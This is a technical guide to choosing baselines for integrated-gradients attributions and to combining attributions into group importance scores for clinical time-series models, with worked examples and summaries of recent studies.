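Using **the same person's earlier record** as the baseline explains why the prediction has changed since yesterday and removes stable differences between people. The earlier record must be the same length as the current one and sensibly aligned with it. This baseline also hides chronic problems. The patient's potassium adds 4 points to the score on both days, so its attribution is zero. That is fine for explaining why an alarm went off today, but a poor guide to what needs treatment.

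**An average over many training records.** This method, called expected gradients, runs integrated gradients from many baselines and averages the results. If $D$ is the distribution of baselines, usually the training data, the attribution is

$$A^{\text{EG}}_{t,d}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\right].$$

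Each sample uses one training record and one random point on the line from that record to the input, so 500 samples need 500 gradient computations. The attributions sum to the output minus the average output over $D$. That average differs from the output for the average record, so potassium gets 3 in the last row of the table but 4 in the second, and the ranking flips.

Expected gradients needs more samples to satisfy completeness than a single baseline does, and two runs differ slightly because the samples are random. It also averages many comparisons into one number, so a patient's potassium of 5 would get an attribution of zero because 5 is exactly as risky as the training average. The result also depends on which patients are in the training data, as it does with a baseline of standardised zeros. Looking at the attributions from individual baselines before averaging them shows how much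 they differ.

### Values that match the baseline

A feature whose value equals its baseline always gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. This is appropriate when the baseline represents a neutral or absent feature, but misleading when the baseline value has a meaning of its own.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and a baseline of any other single colour can't highlight pixels of that colour.

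Another of their examples shows how this could hide a shortcut. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner encoded the digit, from 0 for a zero to 255 for a nine. The network relied heavily on this patch, and expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted it. A black baseline would give the patch zero attribution in every image of a zero, because the patch is also black in those images.

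Their article included one of the early comparisons of baselines, at a time when there was little research on them. They computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs with several kinds of baseline, then replaced the highest-ranked pixels. Training images and uniform random noise did better than most other baselines. A blurred copy of the photograph did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a deletion test can favour the baseline that resembles its replacement values. When they replaced a box around the centre of the attributions, every baseline did about the same and only slightly better than random noise. They did not name a best baseline.

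### Paths through unrealistic series

Even with a realistic baseline, the points on the path between it and the input can be unrealistic. Suppose the baseline is a patient with a fever on day 2 and the input is a patient with a fever on day 5. Halfway along the path, the series has two fevers, each half as high. The training data may include no such patient, but integrated gradients weights the model's gradients there as much as those near the real records. Expected gradients has the same problem, since most of the records it pairs are unrelated.

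TIMING, the method that Jang and colleagues developed for time series, tries to reduce the problem by moving only part of the series at a time. Let $M$ be a random table of zeros and ones. Cells with $M=1$ travel from zero to their real values, while cells with $M=0$ keep their real values throughout. With $\odot$ for cell-by-cell multiplication, the attribution is

$$A^{\text{TIMING}}_{t,d}=x_{t,d}\;\mathbb{E}_M\left[\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right].$$

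The condition $M_{t,d}=1$ restricts a cell's attribution to masks in which that cell moves. The masks consist of random segments, by default 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps, so neighbouring values tend to move or stay together. This keeps the intermediate series closer to the input and lets the gradients reflect what happens when part of the pattern disappears. The method draws a new mask at each point on the path instead of repeating the integral for each mask, and takes about 0.04 seconds per hospital record.

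This method does not preserve completeness. Take the earlier example $F=x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, where ordinary integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ gives each feature 3. Suppose that when one feature moves, the other stays at its real value half the time. If $x_2$ stays at 3, $x_1$ gets $2\times3=6$, and if both move, it gets 3. The average is 4.5, and $x_2$ also gets 4.5. The total is 9, although the output changes by 6. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss. Because of it, an analyst can't use the completeness gap to check convergence.

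TIMING was tested on six real datasets, mostly with a small recurrent network. The deletion test was the same as in the earlier mortality comparison, except that it set the 10% of cells with the largest absolute attributions to zero. Compared with ordinary integrated gradients, TIMING increased the total change in prediction by 8.7% on MIMIC-III, 5.1% on activity monitoring and 11.1% on an epilepsy dataset. On the other three datasets, the increases were 1.0% (Freezer), 34.8% (Wafer) and 109.8% (Boiler).

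When the test replaces cells with averages instead of zeros, the hospital total rises only from 0.243 to 0.250, with a standard error of 0.015 for each. Replacing with zeros may favour TIMING because the cells TIMING moves also start from zero. But on Boiler the gain remains large with averages (0.759 to 1.259), so the method clearly helps on some data.

Masking whole segments also seems to matter. In the earlier test with 50 hospital cells, masking individual cells at random gave at most half of TIMING's gain over ordinary integrated gradients. But removing 20% of the cells at once left about 97% of the network's predictions unchanged with either method. Jang and colleagues consider that test unfair to signed methods, because removing positive and negative contributions together can leave the prediction unchanged.

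TIMING does not remove the need to think about the baseline, because its moving cells start from zero, whatever zero means after scaling.

### Medically meaningful baselines

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* tests whether a realistic healthy baseline gives better attributions in medicine. One of its image datasets, manometry, resembles a multichannel sequence because it records pressure along the oesophagus while a person swallows. Some disorders show up as missing pressure. A baseline of zeros matches the input in those regions, so integrated gradients gives them little or no attribution even though they show the disease.

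One proposed baseline is a counterfactual, a generated version of the patient's own image without the disease. In one method, a variational autoencoder (VAE) compressed the image to a short code, which was adjusted until the classifier labelled the decoded image normal. In the other, a diffusion model added noise to the image, then removed the noise while steering the result towards the normal class, without using the classifier.

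Classifiers were trained on 3,805 manometry images, 10,675 chest X-rays and 3,126 brain scans, and their attributions were evaluated on 80, 263 and 277 diseased images, respectively. The table shows the share of total attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower values are better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
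| Mean of normal images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| One random normal image | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Expected gradients, training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Expected gradients, normal images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The counterfactual baselines did best overall, though a blurred copy of the X-ray came close at 87%. On the brain scans, an all-zero (black) baseline beat every generic healthy one. Tumours are mostly bright in these scans, so black contrasts with them, while another person's brain differs from the patient's almost everywhere. A good healthy baseline therefore also needs to resemble the patient in other respects.

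A counterfactual has a built-in advantage on this measure because it changes little outside the diseased region, and unchanged pixels get no attribution. This doesn't explain the whole result. The plain difference between the image and its counterfactual put 87% to 97% of its total outside the region, so weighting the difference by the network's gradients helped considerably.

A low share of attribution outside the diseased region is evidence that a map is medically plausible, but the classifier may still use information elsewhere in the image. The researchers raise this possibility. When they deleted pixels using a map restricted to the diseased region, the classifier's confidence did not consistently fall faster than with other maps. They could not tell whether the classifier used other regions or reacted to the artificial replacement pixels.

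Counterfactual baselines also depend on a good generator. Training took 28 to 65 minutes for the VAE and about 11 to 41 hours for the diffusion model, after which generating a baseline took at most a few seconds. In the classifier's internal features, the generated chest X-rays were only slightly closer to real healthy ones than the diseased X-rays were. The distance was 414 for the diseased X-rays, 388 with the VAE and 348 with diffusion, while two samples of healthy X-rays were 21 apart. For hospital sequences, a generator would also have to produce realistic measurement times and relations between tests, which seems harder than removing a bright spot from an image.

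### A test against known equations

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a hospital model. Higgs and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified, chaotic model of convection with three equations. They trained a network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance on test data. They computed reference attributions by putting the derivatives of the real equations into the integrated-gradients formula, with the same baseline and path.

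The references differed between kinds of explanation. For every method except one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the same kind of method. With a reference for another kind, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. A low correlation with a supposed ground truth may therefore mean only that the method and the reference measure different things. The same caution applies to comparing integrated gradients from two baselines.

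Good forecasts did not guarantee good attributions. For most methods, attributions agreed less with the matching reference in the stable parts of the system, including regions where the network forecast best. Errors grow slowly in the stable parts, so a network can predict well there without learning the right derivatives.

The test supports integrated gradients as a way of answering a stated question, but it doesn't show which baseline to choose, because the comparison used only the mean state as a baseline. Higgs and colleagues warn that a mean state may never occur. The all-zero state in raw units is no better, because it is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits in its normal motion.

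### Does a smoother method help?

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how the method divides each small change in output along the path. If $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at a point on the path, the attribution is

$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\;\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The fraction is the feature's share of the change at that point. A larger $\tau$ makes the shares more equal, which suppresses spikes in the gradients.

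The maps do become much steadier under small random changes to the input. For one image classifier, the largest change in the map, relative to the change in the input, fell from 30.3 to 1.1. However, as $\tau$ grows, every feature's share approaches the same value, and the map becomes perfectly steady but useless. Myana and colleagues therefore chose an intermediate value, $\tau=3$. On tests of whether the map ranks the right pixels first, their average lead over the strongest competitor was only 0.44%.

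There is less evidence that the method reduces sensitivity to the baseline. The main experiments all use a black image. Myana and colleagues also tried twelve alternatives on two networks, and report that constant baselines gave results close to those from black, while other kinds agreed less well. They argue that their comparisons between methods still hold because every method used the same baseline, but this doesn't show that the choice of baseline is unimportant.

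For a linear model, the gradients are constant, so the shares are the same from every baseline and only the total changes. The ranking no longer depends on the baseline, but only because the new method ignores how far each feature is from its baseline value. For $F=x_1-x_2$ at $(3,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives 3 and −1. The new method gives 1 and 1, so it no longer shows that $x_2$ lowers the output. It also assigns attribution to features that equal their baseline values, and its shares depend on the units of the inputs because the gradients do. These seem like serious drawbacks for hospital data with mixed units.

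### Software defaults

Many analysts never choose a baseline because their software supplies a default. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, uses zeros if the analyst provides none.

By default, Captum sets the baseline to zero for each input separately, which can produce a contradictory record. Suppose a model receives standardised values, a missingness mask and the number of hours since each test. The default baseline then combines average values with a mask that marks every value as unmeasured and elapsed times of zero, which mean that every test has just been done.

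The SHAP library's gradient explainer, which implements expected gradients, requires a background dataset, so analysts have to choose one, but they can still choose carelessly. If an analyst passes the first 100 rows of a file sorted by admission date, every patient's attributions are relative to the earliest admissions.

### Choosing and recording a baseline

An analyst can usually choose the baseline before computing any attributions, which removes the temptation to pick the one that gives the most appealing result.

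1. Write the question as a sentence that names both sides, such as "Why is this patient's predicted risk higher today than yesterday?"
2. Build the baseline in raw units and pass it through the same pipeline as the input. Check that its values, mask and elapsed times describe a possible record, and plot it.
3. Run the model on the baseline. If the question is why the risk is high, a baseline with an even higher predicted risk is the wrong comparison.
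4. List the important features whose values are close to the baseline. They will probably get little attribution, so if one of them is abnormal or clinically meaningful, use another baseline or test that feature by changing its value.
5. Plot the series and the output at a few points along the path. If most of the change in output happens where the series looks impossible, try a baseline closer to the input.
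6. Save the baseline itself, its output, the software version and the reason for the choice. For expected gradients, also save the list of background records, the number of samples and the random seed.

For the patient in the first table, the record could read, "The baseline is the same patient's values 24 hours earlier (lactate 3, potassium 6, score 7). We chose it to explain why the score rose to 9.5 today. Potassium is equally high on both days, so its attribution is zero."

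## Combining attributions into group importance

Integrated gradients produces thousands of attributions for a patient's record, but people usually want to compare a few groups of features, such as laboratory tests and vital signs. Analysts therefore combine the attributions in each group into one score, the group's importance. The common ways of combining them can rank the groups differently, even when the model, input and baseline are fixed.

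### The common summaries

Let $A_{n,t,d}$ be the attribution of feature $d$ at time $t$ for person $n$, for a single head, and let $G$ be a group of $K$ features. For one person, the signed sum and the sum of absolute values are

$$S_n(G)=\sum_t\sum_{d\in G}A_{n,t,d},\qquad M_n(G)=\sum_t\sum_{d\in G}\lvert A_{n,t,d}\rvert .$$

The mean per feature is $M_n(G)/K$. The group's share is $M_n(G)$ divided by the total of $M_n$ over all groups.

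Suppose there is one time step. Group A has one feature with an attribution of 1.0, and group B has ten features with attributions that alternate between +0.2 and −0.2.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean per feature | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Share of the total | 33% | 67% |

Group B is irrelevant by the signed sum, more important than group A by the absolute sum, and less important than A by the mean per feature. The rankings differ because the signed sum measures how far the whole group moved the prediction, the absolute sum measures the group's total attribution regardless of sign, and the mean describes a typical feature in the group.

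Combining people requires another choice. With $N$ people, an analyst can compute the absolute value of the mean or the mean of the absolute values:

$$\Big\lvert\frac1N\sum_n S_n(G)\Big\rvert\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac1N\sum_n\lvert S_n(G)\rvert .$$

If potassium adds 0.1 to one patient's risk and subtracts 0.1 from another's, the absolute value of its mean attribution is 0, but the mean of the absolute attributions is 0.1.

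Signed attributions can be summed and averaged in any order without changing the result. This also holds across retrained models, since *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that averaging integrated gradients over several models gives the attributions for their average output. With absolute values, however, the result depends on whether the analyst takes them before or after summing over time steps, features and people, so a report that mentions only "mean absolute attributions" is ambiguous.

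Published methods differ in whether and when they take absolute values. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) gives a formula with an option for signed or absolute sums over time. Mayank and colleagues took the absolute value of each cell, averaged over time steps and 102 test samples, and converted the results to percentages. They note that a feature can score highly this way even if its signed attributions are mixed or negative overall. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) sums a group's contributions for each person before taking absolute values, so a group never scores more than the sum of its members' scores.

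### Cancellation

A signed sum of zero is sometimes correct. Suppose a model outputs the last temperature reading minus the first, and both readings are one degree above the baseline. The last reading's attribution is +1 and the first's is −1. The signed sum is 0, as it should be, because the temperature didn't change and the output is the same as at the baseline. The absolute sum is 2, which suggests that temperature mattered a lot for this patient.

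Cancellation across people is more often misleading. If a treatment strongly raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it by a similar amount for the other half, its mean signed attribution is near zero even though it affects every patient's prediction.

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, choose which channels of a time series to keep by combining attributions across samples in two ways. They average each channel's attributions over time, then compute the absolute value of the mean and the mean of the absolute values across samples. They keep only channels that score highly on both. They compute attributions by replacing parts of the input and rerunning the model, but the averaging works the same way for integrated gradients.

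On synthetic data with 20 informative and 20 irrelevant channels, the best setup tested kept 19 informative channels and no irrelevant ones. With a baseline of zeros instead of the average of the class means, it kept only 4 informative channels. The rule is cautious about channels with mixed effects across people, but both of its scores start with a signed average over time, so it would drop a channel whose attributions cancel within each series.

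### Group size and sequence length

The sum of absolute values tends to grow with the number of cells because no cell can subtract from it. Suppose the attributions of $n$ cells are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The expected sum of absolute values is then about $0.8ns$, while the signed sum has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt n$. Replacing hourly readings with readings every minute multiplies $n$ by 60. If $s$ stays the same, the expected sum of absolute values grows 60-fold and the typical size of the signed sum grows about 8-fold.

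Dividing by the number of features corrects for group size but lets unused features dilute the result. If group A gains nine columns that the model ignores, its mean falls from 1.0 to 0.1, while both of its sums stay at 1.0. Dividing by the number of time steps has a similar effect when hospital stays differ in length. A total attribution of 0.5 becomes 0.05 per hour for a ten-hour stay and 0.005 for a hundred-hour stay, so short stays dominate the average.

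Large groups also amplify small, systematic shifts. Suppose five vital signs have hourly values for 48 hours, which makes 240 cells, and five laboratory tests have four readings each, which makes 20 cells. (We ignore any credit on gaps.)

| | Vital signs | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution per cell | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Group sum | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Group sum after adding 0.0005 to every cell | 0.24 | 0.21 |

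The shift is only 5% of a laboratory reading's attribution, so it would be hard to see in a heat map of both groups. But it doubles the vital signs' total and ranks them first. A small change of baseline can cause it. In a linear model with a weight of 0.01 on every standardised cell, lowering the baseline by 0.05 standard deviations raises every attribution by 0.0005.

Random shifts change signed sums much less. If each vital-sign cell moved up or down by 0.0005 at random, the group's sum would typically change by about 0.008. An analyst who sees a large change in a group's score should therefore check whether most of its cells moved in the same direction.

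### Averaging and normalising in a brain-imaging study

In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) predicted adolescents' cognitive scores from structural, resting-state and task-based brain scans. They trained a separate network for each kind of scan (MAC-Net for the task-based scans) and used a regression to combine the networks' predictions. Each network also received covariates such as age, household income and the scanner's serial number.

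They averaged signed attributions over the test participants in each of five data splits, then over the splits, and took absolute values only at the end. They acknowledge that positive and negative values can cancel, so the scores measure net attribution, not the average size of a participant's attributions.

The cancellation may be severe because the features were standardised and the baseline was all zeros. If a standardised feature enters the output with a constant weight $w$, its mean attribution is $w$ times its mean over the test participants. That feature mean should be close to 0, so the score is close to 0 however large $w$ is. Two of the three networks pass the covariates straight to a linear output layer, so this applies to age and income in those two networks.

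Attributions for scanner identity do not cancel across participants. Each scanner has a separate column of zeros and ones, and a column's attributions all have the same sign within a data split. This may partly explain why scanner identity had the highest score of any covariate in all 27 summaries. The effect on the final scores is uncertain because they are averages that include two other gradient-based methods, one of which is not subject to this cancellation.

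Rahman and colleagues also caution that a categorical variable's total score can depend on how many columns it has, because they added up the columns' scores. For example, 25 scanner columns with scores of 0.05 each would total 1.25, while a covariate with one column can score at most 1. One remedy is to add up the columns' signed attributions for each participant, take the absolute value, and then average across participants. Each participant then contributes one value, however many scanners there are.

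They also decline to compare the importance of imaging with that of covariates, because they normalised the two sets of scores separately, mapping the lowest score in each set to 0 and the highest to 1. Imaging scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so would covariate scores of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, even though the imaging scores were ten times as large.

Comparing accuracy with and without the scans gives some indication of what they add. For the total cognitive score, the best covariate-only model explained about 25% of the variance, while combining covariates with task-based and resting-state scans explained about 37%.

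### Shares and ranks

Shares add up to 100%, so when one group's share rises, the combined share of the others falls. Suppose vital signs, laboratory tests and drugs have absolute sums of 2, 1 and 1, which makes their shares 50%, 25% and 25%. If retraining raises the first sum to 4, the shares become 67%, 17% and 17%. The sum for laboratory tests is still 1, but someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the model relies less on those tests. Publishing the sums alongside the shares prevents this mistake.

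Shares of signed sums are worse. If two groups have signed sums of 0.6 and −0.5, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 600% and −500%.

The result also depends on whether the analyst computes each group's share before or after averaging across patients. Suppose two groups have absolute sums of 0.09 and 0.01 for one patient, and 1 and 3 for another. The first group's share is 90% for the first patient and 25% for the second, which averages to 57.5% when patients are weighted equally. If the analyst averages the sums first, the first group's share is only 27%, because patients with larger attributions get more weight.

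Ranks don't show how far apart scores are. If three groups score 0.201, 0.200 and 0.199, changes of 0.002 can reverse the order. If they score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top score can fall by almost half without changing any rank. A rank correlation between two setups can therefore be low even though the scores barely differ, or perfect even though they differ substantially.

### Correlated features in different groups

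Retraining can move all of the attribution from one redundant feature to another, as with the two thermometers. If one thermometer belongs to the group "bedside monitor" and the other to "nurses' chart", the group scores at $(3,3)$ are 6 and 0 in one training run and 0 and 6 in the next. If both belong to the group "temperature", its signed sum is 6 in both runs.

The absolute sum is less reliable even when the features share a group. The model $5x_1-3x_2$ makes the same prediction as the earlier model whenever the thermometers agree, but its attributions are 15 and −9. The signed sum is still 6, while the absolute sum rises from 6 to 24.

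More generally, let two features' attributions each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across training runs, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The standard deviation of their sum is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1+\rho)} .$$

When two features' attributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the variation in their sum depends on their correlation $\rho$. If one attribution rises by as much as the other falls, $\rho=-1$ and the sum is constant. The sum varies less than either attribution whenever $\rho$ is below −0.5. If the attributions are independent, the sum's standard deviation is about $1.4\sigma$. Its relative variation can still be lower, because the sum of two equal positive attributions is twice as large as each. But if the average attributions have opposite signs, the sum can be close to zero and its relative variation can be very large. Grouping therefore helps most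 when one feature's attribution tends to fall as the other's rises.

A low score for one group does not show that its data are uninformative. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish between a feature that a model ignores and one that adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. If the thermometers always agree, neither adds information once the other is known, but an accurate model may have to use at least one of them. So the hospital may not need the bedside monitor, despite its score of 6, and the nurses' chart may be useful to other models, despite its score of 0. To find out whether a hospital can do without a group, an analyst should retrain the model without it and compare the accuracy.

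### Changing the features within a group

Analysts can often record the same information in several ways. For example, a model can receive systolic and diastolic blood pressure, or diastolic pressure and the difference between the two. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) prove that the signed sum of a group's attributions stays the same under any invertible affine transformation of the features within the group, as long as the model and baseline are converted too.

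To see why, write $x_G$ and $x'_G$ for the group's values in the input and the baseline. The signed sum is

$$S(G)=\int_0^1 (x_G-x'_G)\cdot\nabla_G F\,d\alpha .$$

Replacing a group's features $x_G$ with $Cx_G+v$, where $C$ is an invertible matrix, multiplies the difference between input and baseline by $C$ and the gradient by $C^{-\top}$. These changes cancel in the dot product, so the group's total attribution stays the same. Affine scale invariance is the special case of a group with one feature.

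Suppose the score is $0.03\cdot\text{systolic}-0.02\cdot\text{diastolic}$, and the patient's pressures are 30 and 20 above the baseline. The attributions are then 0.9 and −0.4. The same score can be written as $0.03\cdot\text{difference}+0.01\cdot\text{diastolic}$, where the difference is systolic minus diastolic pressure and is 10 above its baseline. The attributions are now 0.3 and 0.2. The signed sum is 0.5 both times, but the absolute sum falls from 1.3 to 0.5, and the attribution of diastolic pressure changes sign. The theorem does not guarantee that absolute sums or the attributions of individual members stay the same.

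It also supports the common practice of adding up the attributions of a vector's components in transformers, which represent each code in a health record as a vector. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) does this, and treats a laboratory test and its value as one unit. Rotating the vectors' coordinates and adjusting the model to match would leave this signed sum unchanged but could change a sum of absolute values.

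The invariance does not extend to ratios. In a bankruptcy example, Chen and colleagues replace a company's retained earnings with the ratio of retained earnings to assets, and the combined score of assets and earnings falls from 0.58 to 0.49. This drop depends on an arbitrary choice of the ratio's baseline value, because the baseline is all zeros and the ratio there is 0/0. Setting it to 0 gives 0.49, but setting it to 1, the company's own ratio, gives 0.58 again.

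A group's total attribution can change when raw features are replaced with ratios, because a straight path in ratios, like one in logarithms, is usually curved in raw units. Suppose $F$ is earnings times sales, and assets rise from 1 to 3, earnings from 1 to 6 and sales from 0 to 1. The total attribution for assets and earnings is 2.5 with raw features, but 2.83 if earnings are replaced with the ratio of earnings to assets.

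A group's score can also fall when one of its risk factors gets worse. Chen and colleagues explain the predicted probability of loan default in a model with two late-payment features and one protective feature, using a baseline of zeros. The logit is

$$z=-10+10x_1+10x_2-10x_3 .$$

Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 4, with the other features at 2, lowers the late-payment group's score from 2.00 to 1.50. The predicted probability is almost 1 in both cases, so the two groups' signed sums must add up to almost 1. The protective feature's attribution shrinks from −1 to −0.5, so the late-payment score must fall by 0.5. Explaining the logit $z$ instead avoids the problem in this example, because the late-payment score then rises from 40 to 60.

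### Scoring groups directly

Chen and colleagues recommend computing Shapley values for whole groups instead, as Kamalov did for whole modalities. Any invertible change to the features within a group, such as replacing one with a ratio, leaves the result the same. If the model's output never falls as a risk factor increases, increasing that factor can't lower its group's score. With six groups, an exact calculation needs at most 64 model runs. However, these runs combine some groups' real values with other groups' baseline values, which may produce patients who couldn't exist.

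*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) proposes another direct score, designed for phrases in a sentence. By the paper's definitions, each group's own term is the absolute value of its signed sum, divided by the length of the vector from the baseline to the input within the group. A group's score is the sum of its own term and the terms of all the smaller groups and single features inside it, rescaled so that the full input scores 1.

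If every feature in the example with groups A and B is 1 unit from its baseline, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.61, even though B's attributions cancel out. Sikdar and colleagues intend this, since they require a group to score at least as much as its parts combined. However, dividing by distance makes the scores depend on the units of the inputs.

### Fixing the groups and the summary in advance

Attributions can be combined into group importance in many defensible ways, so an analyst who tries several can usually find one that ranks a favourite group first. The best protection against this is to save the formula and a file that assigns every input column to exactly one group before computing any attributions.

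The choice of groups should depend on the question and the data. Different encodings of the same measurement belong in the same group, as do the columns of one categorical variable. Missingness masks can form groups of their own. The analyst should compute correlations between features in the training data and choose a cutoff in advance, such as 0.9. If two features with a correlation above the cutoff fall into different groups, the results should include a combined score for those groups.

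For most questions about how strongly a group influences predictions, a sensible default is to sum each person's signed attributions within the group, take the absolute value of that sum, and average over people. Attributions with opposite signs then cancel within a person but not between people, and the score doesn't depend on how many columns encode a variable. It is also useful to sum the absolute values of each person's attributions and average those sums over people. Dividing the default score by this second average gives 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so a low ratio indicates that large attributions are cancelling within the group.

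The file should also include a rule for cases where the two summaries disagree. A simple one is to name a most important group only if it ranks first in both, and otherwise just to publish both scores. Under this rule, neither A nor B would be named.

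## Testing whether a result survives other choices

Suppose an analyst has fixed the groups and the formula, trained a model and found that vital signs rank first. The ranking could still depend on the random seed, on whether the network also learned a second task, or on how the analyst scaled the inputs and encoded missing values. To find out, the analyst has to train more models, first with new seeds and then with other setups.

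### Listing the alternatives

An alternative belongs on the list if the analyst would have accepted it as the main setup before seeing any attributions. For a mortality model, the list might look like this.

| Choice | Main setup | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Task setup | Mortality only | Mortality and length of stay |
| Scaling | Standardised | Min-max; logarithm, then standardised |
| Missing values | Mean with a mask | Mean without a mask; last value carried forward, with a mask; learned token |

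The list should exclude mistakes, such as computing the scaling constants after inserting placeholders, and setups that predict much worse than the main one. The analyst should set a limit on the drop in performance in advance, such as 0.01 in AUROC. In the hospital-record benchmark by Fan and colleagues, a transformer predicted length of stay with an accuracy of 24%, while two other networks reached 58% and 59%. If the transformer's feature ranking differed from theirs, that would probably be because it had learned less.

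Each alternative also needs the same amount of tuning, because a learning rate that works for standardised inputs may not work for min-max-scaled ones. The patients, the explained output, the raw-unit baseline and the groups stay the same across all alternatives.

### Measuring seed variation

The next step is to train the main setup at least five times, changing only the seed, which controls the initial weights, the order of the training batches and any dropout.

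The training patients should stay the same. Training on new samples of patients would show whether a result holds for others from the same population, which is worth knowing, but it would make differences between setups harder to see. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures the effects of seed and patient sample separately, retraining each model 100 times with new seeds on fixed data and 100 times on new samples of patients.

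Attributions can vary widely between random seeds even when every model is accurate. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained ten networks for each of nine heart diagnoses on about 870,000 electrocardiograms. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They tested 12 attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and for most of them the average correlation between attribution maps from different seeds was only 0.41 to 0.65.

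Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, changing only the order of the participants during training. For a typical variant, the standard deviation of its importance across networks was 40% to 50% of the mean.

Results for gene activity look more stable. In one analysis in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a gene's percentile rank under integrated gradients typically had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points across seeds. If the rankings were unrelated, it would be about 28 points.

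All these figures are for individual inputs. Group scores may be steadier because shifts between redundant features in the same group can cancel, but the analyst still has to measure this on their own data.

Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Pooling the estimates from seven setups with five seeds each narrows the interval to 0.8 to 1.4 times the pooled estimate, provided the setups have similar seed variation.

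### Changing one choice at a time

The list above has 2 task setups, 3 scalings and 4 encodings, which give $2\times3\times4=24$ combinations. Training each with five seeds takes 120 runs. Changing one choice at a time requires only the main combination and $1+2+3=6$ alternatives, so 7 combinations and 35 runs.

The smaller design measures each effect less precisely because it compares only five trainings with five others. If the standard deviation across seeds is $\sigma$, the difference between two five-training averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/5}\approx0.63\sigma$. The full design estimates the effect of the task setup, averaged over all scalings and encodings, by comparing 60 trainings with 60 others, which gives a standard error of about $0.18\sigma$.

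The one-at-a-time design also misses the 17 setups in which at least two choices change. Suppose laboratory tests lead drugs by 0.10 in the main setup. The lead falls to 0.06 with min-max scaling and to 0.07 with a different placeholder. If the two effects added up, making both changes would leave a lead of 0.03. But if the two choices interact, the lead could be −0.05, which would put drugs ahead, and changing one choice at a time would not reveal this.

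Scaling and encoding are especially likely to interact because scaling changes how a placeholder compares with real readings. For example, a −1 inserted after scaling is equivalent to a fairly low reading in standardised units, but lies outside the range of the training data in min-max units. Testing the six combinations of the two alternative scalings with the three alternative encodings brings the total to 13 setups and 65 trainings, which seems a good compromise if 120 trainings are too many.

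The task setup and the missing-value encoding may also interact if the second task depends on which tests doctors order, because the mask would then be more useful to the shared encoder. An analyst who suspects this can add three more setups.

### Keeping the comparison fixed

A baseline of zeros corresponds to different raw values under different scalings, so if every setup uses it, attributions may differ because of the raw baseline, the model, or both. An analyst can separate these effects by choosing one baseline in raw units and converting it to each model's input scale.

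We can reuse the earlier risk score for pressure and lactate, with the patient whose values are 150 and 4, and assume training maximums of 200 and 10.5.

| Raw baseline | In standardised units | In min-max units |
|---|---|---|
| Means: 120 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 0.10 |
| Minimums: 80 and 0.5 | −2 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

The analyst first keeps the standardised model fixed and computes attributions from both baselines. As before, pressure gets 0.6 and lactate 1.0 with the mean baseline, and each gets 1.4 with the minimum baseline. The difference comes entirely from the change of baseline.

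The analyst then computes attributions for the retrained min-max models using the baseline (0.33, 0.10), which represents the means. Suppose these models are also linear and give average attributions of 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining would then have changed each attribution by only 0.1, and lactate would still rank first. With a baseline of zeros, the same models would give 1.63 and 1.26, and the analyst might wrongly blame retraining for the reversed ranking.

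Log-scaled inputs need an extra step, because a straight path in log units is curved in raw units even after the analyst converts the baseline. The analyst can include the logarithm in the function being explained and integrate in raw units for every model.

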